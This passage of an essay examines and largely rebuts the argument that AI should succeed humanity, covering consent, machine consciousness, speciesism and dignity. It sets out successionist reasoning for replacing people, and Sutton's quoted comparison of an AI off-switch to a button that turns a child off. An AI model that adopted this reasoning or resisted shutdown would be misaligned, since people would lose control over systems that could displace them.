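The argument starts from an idea that many opponents of succession share, which is that experience matters wherever it occurs. If a friendly alien landed tomorrow and turned out to feel pain, it would be wrong to torture it, even though it had no human DNA. The rest of the argument goes roughly like this:

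1. A life matters because of what it contains, such as happiness, understanding and love, and not because of the species it belongs to.
2. A machine could have these things.
3. Machines could have far more of them than people, because they could live longer, copy themselves and settle places where people would die.
4. A future with more of what matters is better than a future with less.
5. So people should let such machines inherit the future, even if humanity dies out.

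Faggella told the New York symposium that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, a flame for which humanity is the torch. If AI could carry the flame much further, he sees no reason to keep it on the old torch. Shapiro (2026), who used to believe in succession and no longer does, finds this conclusion hard to resist. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, he argues that unless people have souls or something like them, there is nothing physically special about them.

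The fourth step is the total view from moral philosophy, which also guided one of the hypothetical machines with 1,000 units to share out. Suppose 8 billion people have 10 units of welfare each, for a total of 80 billion. Replacing them with a trillion machine minds at 1 unit each would raise the total to 1 trillion, but adding the machines and keeping the people would raise it to 1.08 trillion. The argument therefore supports adding machines, and supports removing people only if they use land or energy that would produce more welfare if machines used it.

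Maximizing average welfare can also favor removing people whose lives are good. If each machine had 11 units of welfare and each person had 10, the people would lower the average, and a planner who cared only about the average would want them gone. But a planner who counted what happens to the 8 billion people already alive would see each person's welfare fall from 10 to zero.

### If succession is inevitable

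Sutton argues that AI will inevitably succeed humanity. He says that no government or organisation runs the world on behalf of a united humanity, and that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level. Over time, he argues, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

None of these is as certain as he says. Countries have no common government, yet they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but nobody has credibly claimed to have cloned a person. AI would be harder to restrain because it promises much more money and military power than cloning does, but the lack of a world government doesn't make restraint impossible. Intelligence doesn't always bring power either, as the physicists who designed the atomic bomb did not get to decide where to drop it.

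Even if the prediction that AI will succeed humanity were sound, that would not be a reason to welcome it. Everybody dies eventually, but nobody thinks this excuses murder or makes medicine pointless. If succession were certain, nobody would need to encourage it. Encouragement matters only if people's choices can change the result, and then they can also choose to delay it or insist on conditions. Those people include the resigned employee whom Teslo met, who is building the technology he says nobody can stop.

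Successionists have reason to wait even by their own values. If a machine civilisation might last a billion years, a century's delay would shorten it by a ten-millionth, but replacing humanity with the wrong machines could mean losing all of it. Bostrom made a similar calculation in 2003 and concluded that safety should come far ahead of speed. That conclusion is a problem for anyone who wants both a cosmic future and the fastest possible development of AI.

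### Whether the machines would feel anything

The argument fails badly if the machines have no conscious experience. In Faggella's image, the flame would go out while the torch kept moving. Bostrom described this possibility in *Superintelligence* as a Disneyland with no children, a society full of technical marvels that nobody is there to enjoy.

Scientists don't agree on a test for consciousness. On some theories, running the right kind of program would be enough. On others, consciousness needs a living body, or a physical structure that ordinary computer chips lack. If consciousness does need one of these, a machine could discuss its joys and sorrows without having any. What it said about its feelings would be weak evidence, because language models learn from text by people who do have feelings. When researchers looked for the training text behind an early assistant's claim that it enjoyed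 living, they found that much of the influence came from science fiction.

This uncertainty is also a reason for care in how people treat AI. If a future system can suffer, people could do it great harm by treating it as equipment, and Sutton is right to take that seriously. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports his view that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as mere slaves. He compares these systems with children. In Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, a digest of a *Wall Street Journal* article, he asks whether parents would want a button that turns a child off for doing the wrong thing.

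Most parents would not want the button, but they do teach their children not to hit people, and they expect the police to intervene if a child grows up to be violent. Patel made the milder point to Sutton that parents try to give their children good values before those children have any power. If a machine might be conscious, that is a reason to treat it well, and perhaps a reason not to build it. It doesn't follow that the machine should be in charge of everyone else, since human children are conscious too and that doesn't entitle any of them to rule.

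### What living people have agreed to

Sutton also told Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people." This concession is important because a person can volunteer to have their own mind copied into a machine, if that ever becomes possible, but not a neighbour's. Some of the more than 8 billion people alive will certainly refuse. A voluntary succession would have to leave them the means to live as they like, and the machines would have to keep to that arrangement even after becoming much stronger than the people it protected.

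Torres writes that roughly 8.3 billion people, about the whole population of Earth, do not want superintelligence to take over. Torres cites no poll, and opposition can't be unanimous, because Faggella's event drew some supporters. But there is little sign that the public wants a takeover. Most Americans in Quinnipiac's September poll were concerned about human survival, though the pollsters did not ask whether they would object to a worthy successor.

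Sutton correctly observes that most people already have little influence over who controls atom bombs or governments. But people usually regard this as a fault to correct, and their lack of influence doesn't mean they have agreed to be replaced by AI.

These objections concern people who are alive now or will be, so they don't cover every route to succession. If every couple on Earth freely decided against having children, humanity could end without anyone violating anybody's rights. Even if kind, conscious machines then carried on, many people would feel that something had gone terribly wrong, though a successionist would call that feeling a prejudice.

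### A prejudice in favour of humans

The charge of speciesism comes from debates about animals. The philosopher Peter Singer, who made the word famous in the 1970s, argues that a being's species is no better a reason for ignoring its suffering than a person's race or sex. If that is right, people can't reject a machine's interests by pointing out that it isn't human. Sutton makes his version of the argument from "the point of view of the universe", from which he sees four great stages: dust became stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life now gives rise to designed beings.

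The British philosopher Bernard Williams answered this kind of argument in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published in 2006, after his death. He argued that people who favour humans are not claiming that humans matter most to the universe, since nothing matters to the universe. Humans matter to human beings, and all the concerns that people bring to the question, including their concern for animals, are human concerns. Any person's ranking of stars, people and machines by importance reflects human tastes. Sutton's taste is for intelligence, and someone with other tastes could see whales as the high point of the same history.

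Williams also thought the comparison with racism was misleading. Racists have usually felt a need to back up their prejudice with false claims about the other group, such as that its members are stupid or dangerous. "It's a human being" has never needed further support. People accept it as a reason to pull a stranger out of a river without asking how clever the stranger is.

Near the end of the essay, Williams imagines benevolent, fair-minded aliens who come to know people well and conclude that it would be best to remove them. He thought the right question for a human being would then be "Which side are you on?", even if the aliens' reasoning were excellent.

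Singer replied that people ask this question in wars and ethnic conflicts, usually to silence anyone who doubts their own side. The objection is serious because "one of us" has excused a great deal of cruelty. But loyalty can have limits. A mother may spend her savings on her own children rather than other people's, but she may not injure other people's children to help her own. Similarly, a person might refuse to hand the future to conscious machines and also refuse to torture them.

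Killing billions of people who want to live would be wrong on almost any view, so condemning a violent takeover doesn't require partiality toward humans. Partiality is needed to object to a peaceful end, in which nobody dies early but humanity dies out. In that case, Williams offers reasons for people to care that human life continues, but no argument that would persuade somebody who doesn't care, and he would probably have said that none exists.

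### Dignity that doesn't depend on ability

Many religious people reject an earlier step in the argument for succession. *Antiqua et Nova*, a document on AI that two Vatican departments published in January 2025, bases a person's worth on being created in the image of God, not on skills, intelligence or achievements. On this view, an unconscious patient has the same dignity as a Turing Award winner, and a machine that outperformed both would outrank neither. The document warns that people who treat human and artificial intelligence as equivalent may start to value one another for the work they can do.

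The *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is about "safeguarding the human person in the time of Artificial Intelligence". An encyclical is one of the most authoritative kinds of papal letter. The Pope signed this one on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*. The date links it to the earlier encyclical, which defended industrial workers against employers who treated them as instruments for making money.

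A secular argument supports a conclusion like the Vatican's without relying on its premise, which people who don't believe in God have no reason to accept. If greater intelligence gave a being a stronger claim to exist, more intelligent people would have a stronger claim than less intelligent people, and almost everyone would have a stronger claim than a newborn baby. Human rights law rejects that ranking without mentioning God. A successionist could accept equal rights for everyone above some threshold of consciousness, as many do, but then a superior machine would have no better claim than a person, and the case for replacement would be much weaker.

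The idea of succession has a religious side. Geraci and Robinson find in Moravec and Kurzweil the same pattern as in Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world: the present is flawed, the body is frail, and those who leave both behind enter a glorious new world. Verdon calls e/acc a "meta-religion" and speaks of having faith in the universe's drive towards intelligence. The resemblance to religion doesn't make these thinkers wrong. It is also incomplete, since Moravec hoped to leave the body behind and Christians traditionally hope for its resurrection.

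### Out of the way

Successionists don't think there are too many people. Faggella wants vastly more experience in the universe, whereas A.L.I.E. wanted 6.5 billion fewer people so that the rest could live better. The case for succession doesn't depend on people being redundant at work either, since a worthy successor would be just as worthy if everyone had a job.

The closest fictional counterpart to this view is Archos, the mind in *Robopocalypse* that tells its creator people exist to make intelligent tools and have now finished. Musk's image of humanity as a bootloader is nearly the same idea. Both define humanity by a job, and something that exists only to do a job is no longer needed once the job is done. Archos acts on that conclusion by killing people, whereas Moravec expected people to fade away, Faggella wants them to choose their successor gladly, and Sutton wants the change to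 be voluntary.

Critics doubt that these gentler versions would stay gentle. Lanier describes the believers' attitude as "clearly what we should do is get out of the way", and people seen as being in the way have often been forced to move. If people matter only because they carry consciousness, then the farmland that feeds them could instead power machines that carry more of it, and nothing in the argument rules this out. A successionist can add a rule against harming people who decline to fade, but that rule would need a separate basis, such as those people's rights, and would give them a veto over at least their own part of the future.

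In the *Wall Street Journal* interview, the reporter asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AI systems that decided to wipe out humanity. He replied that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". But most people who object to being killed do so for reasons that have nothing to do with their DNA.
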